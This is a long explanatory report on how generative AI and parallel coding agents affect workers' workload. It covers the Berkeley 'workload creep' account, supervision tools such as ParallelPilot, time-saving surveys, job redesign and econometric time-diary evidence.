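Like Pu and colleagues, Chang and colleagues spoke to small groups of experienced users to find difficulties that new software might solve. Both studies are better evidence of what these difficulties are than of how many workers have them.

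Unfinished tasks accumulate because starting a task has become so much easier than finishing one. Someone who starts five tasks in the morning and finishes three has done more than on a day when they started and finished two, but they go home with two tasks still open. Sending a prompt in the evening may then seem like a way to finish one of them, so parallel work can help blur the boundary between work and time off.

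Willison, a software engineer with 25 years' experience, recognized the pattern when he read the article in February 2026. He got a lot done working on two or three projects in parallel, but after an hour or two he had almost no mental energy left for the day. He had also spoken to people who were losing sleep because they couldn't resist "just one more prompt." In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, he described running four agents on four separate problems and being "wiped out for the day" by about 11 a.m.

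Willison's account is one expert's testimony, not a measurement of fatigue across many workers. It is still useful because he is enthusiastic about these tools and skilled with them, so neither dislike nor inexperience explains the exhaustion. It also suggests that parallel work doesn't have to lengthen the day. Someone who can stop at 11 a.m. might even work fewer hours, but an employee with meetings all afternoon has to carry on tired.

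### What a supervision tool relieved

The most detailed account of this kind of work is *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 the researchers interviewed 14 developers in their own research organization at Microsoft, all with extensive experience of running several AI coding sessions at once. Running three sessions at a time was most common. On average, the developers estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running several sessions, 49% using a single session and 6% working without AI. The researchers had sought out heavy users, so these shares don't show how ordinary developers divide their time.

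They usually opened another session when they had idle time. One developer recalled a well-known cartoon in which programmers excuse their idleness by saying that their code is compiling, or being converted into a form the computer can run. The developer said that excuse no longer worked with five or six AI tasks going, because one of them nearly always needed an answer or redirecting.

Long and colleagues divide the resulting supervision into two kinds of work:

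- Coordination means splitting a project into tasks, deciding which must come first, giving each agent the information it needs and keeping agents from changing the same files. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.
- Monitoring means following what each agent is doing and noticing when it finishes, fails, stalls or needs an answer. Developers most often missed errors and questions, the two signals that called for an immediate response, so an agent could sit idle until someone happened to look.

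All 14 described this kind of burden. One returned to a session and could not remember the instructions it had started from. Coordination and monitoring produce no code, and a developer who finishes one task before starting the next needs much less of both. Any estimate of the time parallel agents save therefore has to subtract the time spent supervising them.

The researchers built a tool, ParallelPilot, to take over some of this supervision. It suggests which tasks can safely run together, keeps a record of each session and shows the state of every agent on one screen. In August 2026, 16 developers from the company tried it. Each worked on two small software projects, one with the tool and one without, with six tasks and 20 minutes per project. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either condition.

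| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching sessions (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

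Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool and spent less effort on tracking, even though they were running about one more agent. Much of the strain of parallel work therefore seems to come from bookkeeping, which software can take over. The differences in control and in redirecting agents were small enough to be due to chance, but with only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

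People can know that an agent needs attention without knowing what to tell it. Nine of the 16 participants found the agents' output equally easy to verify with and without ParallelPilot. Some thought they understood the work less well with the tool. Without it, they had to reconstruct the state of each session whenever they came back, which was tiring but refreshed their memory and helped them judge the results. One participant admitted to "not thinking as hard" with ParallelPilot, and another compared the change to an engineer becoming a manager.

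Participants also expected to be comfortable supervising four agents with the tool, compared with two or three without it. If people respond to easier supervision by adding agents, they will lose some of the relief. Twenty-minute sessions are too short to show whether that would happen over months of ordinary work, or how tired people would be by the end of a day.

Some of the gain may not be due to the software. Before using ParallelPilot, participants watched a five-minute video about it and the methods behind it, and six of the eight who used the tool first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it. The trial also left out code review and merging, so the gain in tasks per minute doesn't account for the time a real company would spend checking the work. Engineers at the company in the Haas study were spending more of their time on that checking.

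## How the authors connect extra effort to workload creep and burnout

Ranganathan and Ye think the extra work from wider jobs, interrupted breaks and parallel tasks is hard to drop even after people have finished trying out a new tool, because they come to expect it of one another. They warn of "workload creep," a gradual increase in a person's work that nobody decided on and that people notice late.

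### From ability to expectation

Ye described the process to Counts as a vicious cycle. AI increases what people can do, so they produce more. The higher output raises expectations, which push people to take on still more. As a result, Ye said, "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance." For example, a product manager might please everyone by attaching a working prototype to a proposal. By the fourth or fifth time, a proposal without a prototype looks unfinished.

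The magazine article contains a slightly different version, which Landymore quotes. AI speeds up certain tasks, which raises expectations for speed, and workers then rely on AI more. This reliance leads them to attempt a wider range of work, which increases the amount and density of their work. It also helps explain why people can't easily go back to working without AI. Once a deadline is based on AI use, an employee who would rather do the task by hand no longer has time.

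Expectations at the company rose largely through "what became visible and normalized in everyday work," according to the article as quoted by FlowingData (2026), a site about data visualization. Nobody needed to announce a higher standard. For example, if one colleague starts answering requests within the hour, a reply the next morning begins to look slow. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, describes a similar cycle in which managers notice the faster output and raise workloads. In Ranganathan and Ye's account, employees can raise the standard for one another, so there is no decision for anyone to challenge.

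### Exciting moments and a tiring whole

Ye was most surprised by the contrast between exciting moments with AI and work that, as a whole, sounded busier and harder to leave. That contrast also helps explain how workloads can creep up unnoticed.

A prompt can turn a rough idea into a working web page within minutes. The extra work comes later and in small pieces, such as a check after lunch, a question from a colleague who has started using the page, or a repair next month. Someone who judges each use of AI separately may approve of nearly all of them and still dislike how much work they add to the week.

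Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one employee had expected AI to save time and allow for less work, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more." The employee was looking back over a long period, and their workload may not have grown, since "the same amount" would mean only that AI hadn't reduced it as expected.

Managers have even less evidence of strain. They see more prototypes, quicker replies and staff who seem keen, and people seldom complain about work they chose to do. EMARKETER, a market research company, notes that strain can go unnoticed because the extra effort is voluntary and often rewarding.

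Much of the extra effort is also hard to see. For *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026) interviewed 14 system administrators and other IT professionals who used generative AI every day. They described rewriting prompts, repeatedly explaining the same context to the AI, and testing its answers. This work rarely counted when others judged their productivity. Two employees who each deliver ten reports a week can look identical to a manager, even if one stops work at 5 p.m. and the other keeps prompting through lunch and into the evening. Ranganathan and Ye warn that organizations may struggle to tell "genuine productivity gains from unsustainable intensity" (quoted in Willison).

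However, the contrast that surprised Ye may come from the questions themselves. People tend to talk about what they can do with a new tool when asked about it, and to complain about being busy when asked about work in general, as office workers did long before generative AI. Ye also asked what had changed since AI arrived, but the answers help separate new busyness from old only as far as interviewees could remember.

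### How faster tasks can make a longer week

In a hypothetical example, a product manager saves 5 hours a week by drafting documents with AI, but spends 3 hours building prototypes that nobody would have built before, 2.5 hours steering and checking AI output, and 1 hour writing prompts in the evening. The manager now works 1.5 hours more each week, and an engineer spends 2 more hours reviewing the prototypes.

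| Change in weekly hours (invented) | Product manager | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | −5 | 0 |
| Building prototypes | +3 | 0 |
| Steering and checking AI output | +2.5 | 0 |
| Evening prompts | +1 | 0 |
| Reviewing prototypes | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +1.5 | +2 |

The product manager works 1.5 hours more, and the two together work 3.5 hours more, although every AI-assisted task is faster. Even if all the checking time is counted toward the documents, they take 2.5 hours less than before. The prototypes take far less time than the product manager would have needed without AI. If a survey asked how much time AI saves on documents, the product manager could truthfully answer "5 hours a week."

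The prototypes turn the time saved into extra work. Without them, the product manager would work at least 1.5 hours less than before AI, and the engineer would have nothing extra to review. But the result also depends on who would otherwise have built the prototypes. If the engineer would have spent 6 hours building them by hand, the two people together save 2.5 hours, although the product manager takes on that work and has a longer week.

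*Queue & AI* (2026) studies a similar problem with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Its model includes rework and lets people check only some of the AI's output. In the model, AI can stabilize an overloaded workflow only if it reduces the total human attention the work requires, including review and expected rework. Otherwise queues grow even when the average task gets faster.

The engineer's 2 hours can therefore matter more than they seem to. In a simple queue, jobs arrive at random and one person handles them one at a time. If the jobs stay about the same size, the average wait is proportional to:

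share of time busy ÷ share of time free

Suppose the engineer was busy for 34 hours of a 40-hour week. The ratio of busy to free hours is 34 ÷ 6, or about 5.7. Two more hours of review raise it to 36 ÷ 4, or 9, so colleagues wait nearly 60% longer for the engineer's help. Some will probably start another task in the meantime, or ask an AI instead.

### Which links the researchers observed

Some links in Ranganathan and Ye's account are better supported than others. Published descriptions rarely specify whether a finding came from observation or interviews, so the table below is based partly on what Ye could have observed.

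| Part of the account | Main support |
|---|---|
| Staff tried new kinds of work and ran tasks side by side | Observation, backed by interviews |
| Engineers spent more time on colleagues' AI-assisted code | Observation and interviews, with no published count of hours |
| Staff felt more pressure than before AI | Interviews |
| Breaks became less restful for some people | Interviews |
| Expectations for speed rose | The researchers' interpretation of what they saw and heard |
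| Higher expectations led people to expand their work further | The researchers' interpretation, with no published case that follows one person through every step |
| Burnout, weaker decisions, lower quality and staff leaving | Warnings about later effects |

The hardest step to establish is that higher expectations lead people to take on still more work. Someone who takes on more work in the sixth month may be doing so because colleagues expect it, because they have better tools, or because they enjoy the work. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to see expectations rise first and people then add work to meet them.

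Other studies better support the claim that expectations rise. Abou Khamis and colleagues interviewed one professional who had seen delivery times for some projects fall from two months to two weeks. People who worked without AI, sometimes because their team was not allowed to use it, risked looking slow. Participants also held themselves to the faster pace without pressure from a manager. One felt bad about going back to manual research, which took a full day instead of 15 to 30 minutes.

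In other workplaces, the pressure came directly from management. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, one participant said bosses now assumed everything could go faster and were "giving me more work to do in less time." Others in the study found that AI made their work easier. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company and found that workload intensification was one of several costs of adopting AI. The company promoted AI heavily and gave staff a "maturity model" for assessing their own use, so the finding applies less well to a firm where using AI was optional.

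A much larger survey suggests that many people escape this step, at least for a while. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. Among AI users, 79% said it had improved their productivity, but only 29% said it had increased what others expected of them. At least half of the users must therefore have felt more productive without noticing higher expectations:

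79% − 29% = 50%

The respondents came from an online research panel and don't represent the public sector as a whole. Many were also using AI on their own initiative. In the European Union countries surveyed, 65% used generative AI, while 19% said their organization had adopted AI. Managers who don't know that AI has sped up a task have little reason to ask for more work. Their expectations may rise once AI use becomes more open, or they may stay lower in schools and hospitals than in software companies.

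Managers seem more likely to notice a change. *How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum* (Schawbel, 2026), a commentary by the head of a workplace research firm, reports that 54% of managers say AI has directly increased workplace expectations. But that question was about the workplace in general, while Esnaashari and colleagues asked respondents about their own jobs, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

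Ranganathan and Ye's account ends with a forecast. Ye told Counts that constant switching and reduced recovery "can impair judgment and increase errors" over time. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) quotes the pair warning of fatigue, burnout and "a growing sense that work is harder to step away from." ITPro also warns of lower-quality work and higher staff turnover. Its headline describes teams as already facing "higher levels of burnout," but the article treats burnout as a risk once the enjoyment of experimenting fades.

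Burnout is lasting exhaustion and detachment caused by chronic stress at work. Some interviewees felt stretched or found that lunch breaks no longer refreshed them, which might lead to burnout but might also pass after a holiday or a quieter month. The published accounts contain no burnout scores, sick days or error counts. Departures would be hard to interpret even if the researchers had counted them. A company of 200 that normally loses 15% of its staff a year would lose about 20 people in eight months, and 25 departures could easily be chance.

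Some short-term evidence goes against the warning about quality, since He and colleagues found no rise in reversed code changes at the company that doubled its output.

### What would stop the cycle

A self-reinforcing cycle doesn't have to grow forever. Suppose each extra hour of work raises expectations enough to draw out *r* further hours, which raise expectations in turn. As long as *r* is below 1, the total settles at:

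total extra work = first extra work ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is zero, an initial 2 extra hours a week remain 2. If *r* is 0.5, they grow to 4 and stay there. If *r* is 1 or more, the hours keep growing until people run out of time or refuse. These numbers are invented, and the Haas findings don't provide a way to estimate *r*, so it's unclear from them whether the increase in work is permanent but limited or keeps growing.

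Fixed targets would bring *r* close to zero. A product manager who must write two proposals a month, with or without AI, can finish early and stop. But the target has to stay the same even after people start exceeding it. If this year's output determines next year's target, employees have a reason to hide how much they can do, which economists call the ratchet effect. Walther proposes that companies limit how much workloads and productivity expectations can rise after they introduce AI, but doesn't report a test of the idea.

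One reason to expect a stronger cycle at a technology company than in many other workplaces is that a software product can always have another feature, so the people who make it can keep turning saved time into more work. By contrast, a payroll clerk who has paid everyone has no more payroll to run that month, though a manager may still assign something else.

The cycle may not start if workers keep the time they save, because colleagues who see the same output as before have no reason to expect more. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it reduced their working time by an average of 3.8%. People who saved more time didn't report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains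 mainly as leisure on the job.

However, about half of these users had saved almost no time, and a single survey can't show whether expectations would rise later. Suh and Oh think turning the time savings into higher productivity will probably require organizations to reward extra output rather than saved time. A company that did so would make expectations rise with output, which most of these workers seem to have avoided.

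## The view that AI saves time and makes jobs better

The Korean workers who took their saved time as leisure fit a more hopeful account than Ranganathan and Ye's. Supporters of the hopeful account argue that AI gives many workers time back and that a wider job is often a better one. Royle (2026), in *Workers are using AI to sneak out for spin classes*, quotes Kimberly Storin, marketing chief of the video-meeting company Zoom, who says AI is beginning to remove much of "the busywork that fills the day." Microsoft makes the case for better jobs in its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), arguing that as AI agents do more of the execution, people have "more room to direct the work, make the calls, and own the outcomes."

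Most of the organizations that publish evidence for this view, including Zoom and Microsoft, sell AI products. The main exception is the US Census Bureau.

### How much time people say they save

In March 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau asked US workers whether they used AI for any of 11 job tasks, such as writing, coding or searching for information. About 55% did, and 70% of those had used it at work in the past week. The bureau asked these recent users how many more hours their work would have taken without AI. According to the bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 25% answered less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four. Another 10% said AI had saved them no time, and 3% said it had made their work take longer.

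So 86% of recent users saved some time. The share of all workers is much smaller:

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.86 ≈ 0.33

About a third of US workers therefore saved time with AI that week, and about 12% saved one to two hours. If the people in the top group saved six hours each and everyone else saved the midpoint of their range, the average recent user saved about two hours, or 5% of a 40-hour week.

Surveys by companies give much higher figures. For *AI at Work* (2026), BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on reorganizing around AI, surveyed 11,749 people at companies with revenues of at least $100 million. Among regular AI users, 42% of those who don't manage anyone said they saved at least eight hours a week, as did 52% of managers and 60% of senior leaders. Zoom and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed more than 1,000 knowledge workers. Among those using AI, 76% reported saving at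 least half an hour a day, and 43% at least an hour.

| Survey | Whose answers | What they estimated | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US workers who used AI in the past week | Extra hours needed to finish their work without AI | 30% said three hours or more | Nothing related to AI |
| BCG | Office workers who use AI at least several times a week | Hours saved per week | 52% said eight hours or more | Consulting |
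| Zoom, reported by Royle | Knowledge workers who use AI | Time saved per day | 76% said half an hour or more | Meeting software with AI features |
| Hinds and colleagues | Full-time workers who mostly use a computer | Hours saved per week through automation | About 11 on average | Workplace AI |

Some of the gap comes from who answered. BCG counted only people who used AI at least several times a week, whereas someone who had used it once could answer the Census question. The Census survey also covered people outside office jobs. But respondents to all four surveys had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and they may not have worked that way for a year or more. Someone who no longer drafts reports themselves can easily misremember how long it took.

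According to all the surveys, most regular AI users save some time. Estimates for a typical user vary from a couple of hours to a full day a week, and the lower figure comes from the organization with the least to gain from a high one.

### What happens to the saved time

Zoom's survey most directly supports the idea that workers keep the time AI saves them. Of the AI users, 80% said they would use the time gained for a genuine break, and 70% said AI was helping them step away from their screens. The 70% figure is better evidence of an actual change, because the 80% figure describes what people would do. Remote workers ran errands or exercised, while people in offices caught up with colleagues or scrolled on their phones. Even so, three-quarters of all respondents said they ate lunch while working at their desks.

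Interviews suggest that some workers keep much more than a lunch break's worth of the time AI saves them. For *Working with AI* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, writes that the researchers chose the companies for their range, from law firms to truckers, and do not treat them as representative. The Chinese business site Huxiu describes several of the cases in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). One executive found that employees would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week they saved walking their dogs. A private-equity manager suspected that some people at companies the fund had invested in were working half days. An employee at a building-materials company said a series of small automations had changed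 their life.

These workers got time back partly by keeping quiet about it, which also kept their managers from raising expectations. That fits Ranganathan and Ye's account, in which extra output becomes standard only after others can see it.

Anthropic's researchers also sorted the uses of AI by who benefited. Among the uses where interviewees described a benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs, and only 7% benefited employees directly. Most of these direct benefits came from removing tedious work or making the job more pleasant. Just 1% of all the uses gave employees more rest.

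That 1% probably understates how much rest people gained. It is a share of uses, so one automation that frees ten hours counts the same as one that frees ten minutes. Managers also can't report time that their staff hide from them. But the hidden rest would have to be large to overturn the finding that companies mainly use AI to produce more.

In BCG's results, 58% of employees who don't manage anyone said they did not put the time AI saved them into more strategic work, and 66% received little or no guidance on how to use it. BCG warns executives that the time "leaks out of the organization." Some of it may go to routine work, but some may go to the rest that Zoom's respondents describe, and an employee might reasonably see that rest as the main benefit of AI.

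Jabra, which makes headsets and conferencing equipment, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Zoom after surveying more than 6,000 knowledge workers. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 85% were doing more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, while only 35% said any part of their work had shrunk. Jabra says saved time goes into more decisions and responsibilities rather than becoming "spare capacity." However, the survey covered several types of work, and most people will find at least one that has grown, whether or not they use AI. Jabra also benefits if companies believe that work increasingly happens in meetings.

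### Why a wider job can be a better one

Even if people spend the saved time on more work, they may prefer the new work to the old. A product manager who uses AI to change software takes on an extra task but spends less time waiting for an engineer. The manager may also learn how the product works, do more varied work and see an idea through to the end.

On this view, workload alone is a poor measure of how good a job is. Someone can work harder and still be better off if they chose the new tasks and those tasks replace duller ones, or if the skills help them later. The argument is strongest for people with few specialist colleagues.

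Microsoft's survey suggests that many AI users see their jobs this way. The research firm Edelman Data x Intelligence surveyed 20,000 knowledge workers who used AI for work, in ten countries, between February and April 2026. Of these, 66% said AI had let them spend more time on high-value work, and 58% said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier. Among the 16% whom Microsoft classed as the most advanced users, 80% said they were producing such work.

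The question about high-value work names AI as the cause but leaves respondents to decide what counts as high-value. The comparison with a year earlier also reflects ordinary experience, since new recruits can usually do more after a year, with or without AI. Microsoft's combined measure of AI's impact included survey answers about creativity, new kinds of work and a feeling of control, but the items it lists do not include the amount of work or the hours people spent on it.

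Microsoft also analyzed about 105,000 conversations with Copilot, its AI assistant, and found that 49% supported analysis, problem-solving, evaluation or creative thinking. This shows that people use AI for demanding work, but not whether they get better at it. Among the most advanced users, 43% did some work without AI to keep their skills sharp, compared with 30% of other users.

Anthropic's interviews include examples of wider jobs. A former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, built a program to monitor filtration rates and learned only from Claude that it was written in Python. Both could solve a problem they understood well without first persuading a programmer that it mattered. How much programming they learned is less certain, especially since Li and colleagues found that people learned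 from vibe coding only if they could already code.

When workers use AI to build things without specialists, someone also has to maintain what they build. The operations director at a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard with AI, but dropped the idea after working out who would have to maintain it. Ready-made software cost only $30 to $100 a month, and the firm didn't want its recruiting managers to become part-time software engineers. At the company in the Haas study, some of this work fell to engineers, who had to review and repair their colleagues' code, so AI could improve a product manager's job while making an engineer's job worse.

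### Companies that redesigned jobs

Anthropic found that the uses of AI its interviewees valued most were often ones that reorganized roles. Some companies combined product management, design, development and testing into one position. Others gave one salesperson responsibility for a customer from first contact to later support. Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* that the approach was to move people toward work that AI can't yet do.

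A project manager at a construction company used to phone every building site each morning and compile the answers into a daily report for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the project manager uses the time to talk to clients about more important problems. Here a new task replaced an old one, whereas in Ranganathan and Ye's account people added tasks on their own initiative and nobody decided what they should stop doing.

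BCG reports that 68% of respondents enjoyed work more at companies that were redesigning work or building new products around AI, compared with 48% at companies that only handed out tools. Respondents at the redesigning companies were also more likely to save at least a day a week (53% against 31%). The comparison can't establish that redesign made people happier, because companies that can afford it may be better places to work anyway. BCG also earns money by helping companies with such projects.

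Workload also affects whether a redesigned job is better. The combined product role in Anthropic's study would give one person variety and control over a whole project, but it also includes the work of several specialists. The employee gets a more interesting job if the company keeps the number of projects per person low, but the job could be exhausting if it expects each person to match the output of the former team.

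### Wider jobs and fewer hires

In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, Neely (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies in Anthropic's study said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because automation had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more, mainly to introduce the tools. Neely cautions that a vendor interviewing its own customers provides "a signal rather than a census."

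This is partly good news for current employees, who kept their jobs and in some cases got more interesting ones. But they may also have to do some of the work of the people the company did not hire. They need not work harder if AI does all of that work, but if it does most of it and leaves the checking, exceptions and decisions, they have to take those on. Ranganathan and Ye described the same pattern, writing that employees had absorbed work that might once have justified extra staff.

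One company in Anthropic's study introduced a tool to check documents against its approval rules, hoping to double each reviewer's output and cut the following year's planned hiring by more than 90%. Some reviewers could finish a document in two minutes with the tool, while others still took more than ten. Managers found it hard to persuade reviewers to accept twice the workload and considered offering gift cards. While reviewers resisted, they kept some of the benefit of the faster reviews.

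Gains in skill may also harm people who haven't been hired yet. Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. The executives gained the independence from specialists that supporters of wider jobs describe. But Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. A law firm in the study faced a similar problem when AI began drafting some of its documents, so it had junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together so that the juniors could still develop judgment.

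### How the Berkeley authors might reply

The published accounts of the Haas study contain no reply to these surveys, so what follows is inferred from the study itself. Ranganathan and Ye would probably accept that AI saves time on individual tasks and that many people enjoy their wider jobs, since Ye heard the same from employees. Ranganathan also co-wrote the survey behind the 11-hour figure, whose subtitle refers to "the hidden human labor of AI at work." Both researchers would dispute that the excitement lasts.

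The argument that wider jobs are better depends heavily on workers choosing the extra work, and in the researchers' account, rising expectations gradually take that choice away. Workers surveyed in their first month of using AI would say their jobs had improved, but they might not say so a year later.

In BCG's data, the link between a higher mental load and greater enjoyment of work appears weaker among people who have used AI for longer. Among those who had used it regularly for less than six months, the share who enjoyed work more was 43 percentage points higher for people with a higher mental load than for people without one. Among those with more than a year's regular use, the gap was 21 points. BCG calls the early period a "honeymoon" and concludes that a clear company strategy matters more later on. BCG sells strategy advice, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

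The difference only partly supports the Berkeley study's account of fading excitement. Demanding work was still associated with greater enjoyment after a year, and BCG found that 67% of all regular users enjoyed their work more, although 41% also reported more mental strain. Employees who managed nobody were less positive than leaders (57% against 77%), perhaps because leaders have more say over which tasks they take on. BCG also compared different people rather than following the same people over time, so anyone who grew tired of AI and stopped using it regularly would be missing from the experienced group, which would make long-term use look better than it is.

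Supporters of wider jobs can reasonably reply that excitement fades in most jobs, and that losing it doesn't cancel the benefits. A product manager who has learned to test code keeps that skill after the novelty is gone, and may still prefer building a prototype to waiting two weeks for an engineer, even once prototypes are an expected part of the job. To refute this argument, Ranganathan and Ye would need to show that workers came to dislike the extra tasks rather than just getting used to them.

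Anthropic's workforce gives some idea of what heavy AI use looks like after the early experiments. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. But reading everything their agents produced would have taken even nontechnical staff half the working week, so employees began building tools to monitor the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that the median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Although a fast-growing AI company has other reasons to hold more meetings, the saved time seems to have gone largely into producing more and keeping up with the output.

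### Why time saved can rise along with hours worked

The Census question compares the work a person did with AI this week to the same work done without it. Ranganathan and Ye's claim is about how this week's work differs from what the person would have been doing if AI had never arrived. The two comparisons give the same answer only if AI doesn't change which tasks the person does.

Suppose an analyst worked 40 hours a week before AI. The same reports now take 34 hours, but the analyst also builds dashboards, which take 7 hours with AI and would take 20 without it. The analyst now works 41 hours. Doing all of it without AI would take 60 hours, so the truthful answer to the Census question is 19 hours, even though the working week is an hour longer than before. In general:

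change in hours worked = extra tasks at the old speed − time saved

For the analyst, that is 20 − 19 = 1. The survey measures only the time saved. If the analyst adds a second dashboard project of the same size, the reported saving rises by 13 hours, but the working week also grows by 7 hours. Task expansion can therefore make the savings in a survey look larger, so a high figure is consistent with either side's account.

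Other ways of measuring productivity have the same limit. In a separate study of its users, Anthropic had Claude rate their descriptions of how AI affected their productivity. On the seven-point scale, 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant increasing gains. A person who finished a four-hour job in half the time received a 5. The rating would be the same whether that person went home two hours early or started another job.

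Surveys of time saved are evidence against the broadest reading of the Harvard Business Review title, that AI never reduces anyone's work. Together with reports of longer breaks and half days, they make it likely that some people now work less. They can't show how many, because researchers would also need to ask about total hours and effort, preferably surveying the same people before and after they start using AI. Danish research comes closer to an answer by matching workers' chatbot use to records of their hours and job moves.

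## The view that employers and competition drive the extra work

Someone who saves time with AI can rest or do more work, and the choice may depend on who benefits from the extra work. Willison (2026) quotes Steve Yegge, a former Google programmer, who imagines an employee who is the only person at a company using AI. To impress the employer, the employee works eight hours a day at ten times the usual productivity. The employer gets all the extra value, because nobody's salary rises tenfold to match, and the employee ends up exhausted and disliked. The employee could instead do a normal day's work in 48 minutes, but would probably have to hide the other seven hours of free time to keep them.

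People who take this view can accept most of what Ranganathan and Ye observed but disagree about the cause. A product manager may volunteer to build a prototype only because a colleague built one last week or because the company might cut staff. The employer may feel pressure too, if competitors are using AI to deliver sooner or charge less.

### Why a more productive hour can lengthen the day

Jiang and colleagues base their predictions on a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1987. An employer can't observe effort directly, so it pays partly by results:

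pay = fixed amount + β × output

Output depends on the worker's effort, on how much each unit of effort produces (*p*) and on luck. A higher β gives the worker more reason to try hard, but it also makes pay depend more on luck, which the worker dislikes. In a simple version, where each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last, the worker's effort and the employer's best choice of β are:

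effort = β × *p*

β = *p*² ÷ (*p*² + *n*)

Here *n* combines the amount of luck in measured output with the worker's dislike of risk. If *p* and *n* are both 1, β and effort are both 0.5. If AI makes effort 20% more productive, the employer raises β to 0.59 and effort rises by about 42%, to 0.71. If AI instead helps the employer measure work more accurately and halves *n*, β and effort both rise to 0.67, a third above their original level.

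Self-employed people already keep everything they produce, so better monitoring should not change how hard they work, but higher productivity should still lead them to work more.

In this basic model, the employee is no better off in either case. The employer adjusts the fixed amount until the job is only just worth keeping, so any rise in pay only makes up for the extra effort and risk. Employees gain only if their alternatives improve, for example because other companies want to hire them. Jiang and colleagues add that people who become better off usually want more free time, so they expect AI to lengthen the workday most where employees have few alternatives. Strong competition for customers should have a similar effect, because employers then use the gains to cut prices or improve service and have less to share with staff.

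### Two decades of time diaries

Jiang and colleagues tested these predictions with the American Time Use Survey, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people to account for all 24 hours of the previous day in blocks of 15 minutes. The data cover 2004 to 2023 and include 124,385 people aged 16 to 65, excluding the technology sector. People probably remember yesterday better than they can estimate a typical week. But each person takes the survey only once, so the researchers had to compare different people instead of following the same ones.

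Jiang and colleagues estimated how exposed each occupation was to AI, because the diaries don't record whether anyone used it. They collected about 9,000 of the most frequently cited US patents on AI granted since 2000, and official descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They used one of OpenAI's GPT models to rate how closely each patent matched each occupation, from 1 to 10, and to classify the invention as mainly helping workers or replacing them. They then added up the ratings over five years and ranked the occupations from 1 to 100.

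Management analysts rank near the top and barbers near the bottom. Data entry keyers are also highly exposed, but mostly to inventions that could do their job for them. To study the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Jiang and colleagues compared diaries from 2022 and 2023. For this comparison they used another team's ranking, based on whether ChatGPT could help with each occupation's tasks.

The table shows the difference in weekly working time associated with moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of each ranking.

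| Comparison | Period | Difference in weekly work |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations with more and less AI exposure | 2004–2023 | +2.25 hours |
| The same occupation as its exposure changed | 2004–2023 | +1.15 hours |
| Exposure to generative AI, before and after ChatGPT | 2022–2023 | +3.75 hours |
| Exposure to AI monitoring, before and after the 2020 shift to remote work | Up to 2023 | +2.2 hours |

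Leisure fell by 1.55 hours a week in the first comparison and by 3.85 hours after ChatGPT's release. Over the two decades, people mainly gave up relaxing, socializing and other leisure away from screens, which Jiang and colleagues consider more restorative than television or video games. After ChatGPT's release, they found no clear increase in working hours in occupations that already averaged at least 45 hours a week. AI may therefore have lengthened ordinary work weeks more than very long ones, although fewer than 1,000 respondents were in the long-hours occupations.

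The ChatGPT estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 hour to nearly 7. It is also surprisingly large for 2023, when many people had barely started using AI at work. If a third of the people in a highly exposed occupation used AI and nobody in a less exposed one did, each user would have had to work about 11 extra hours a week to produce a difference of 3.75 hours. Some of the increase could have come from nonusers trying to keep up, but a difference this large probably has other causes too.

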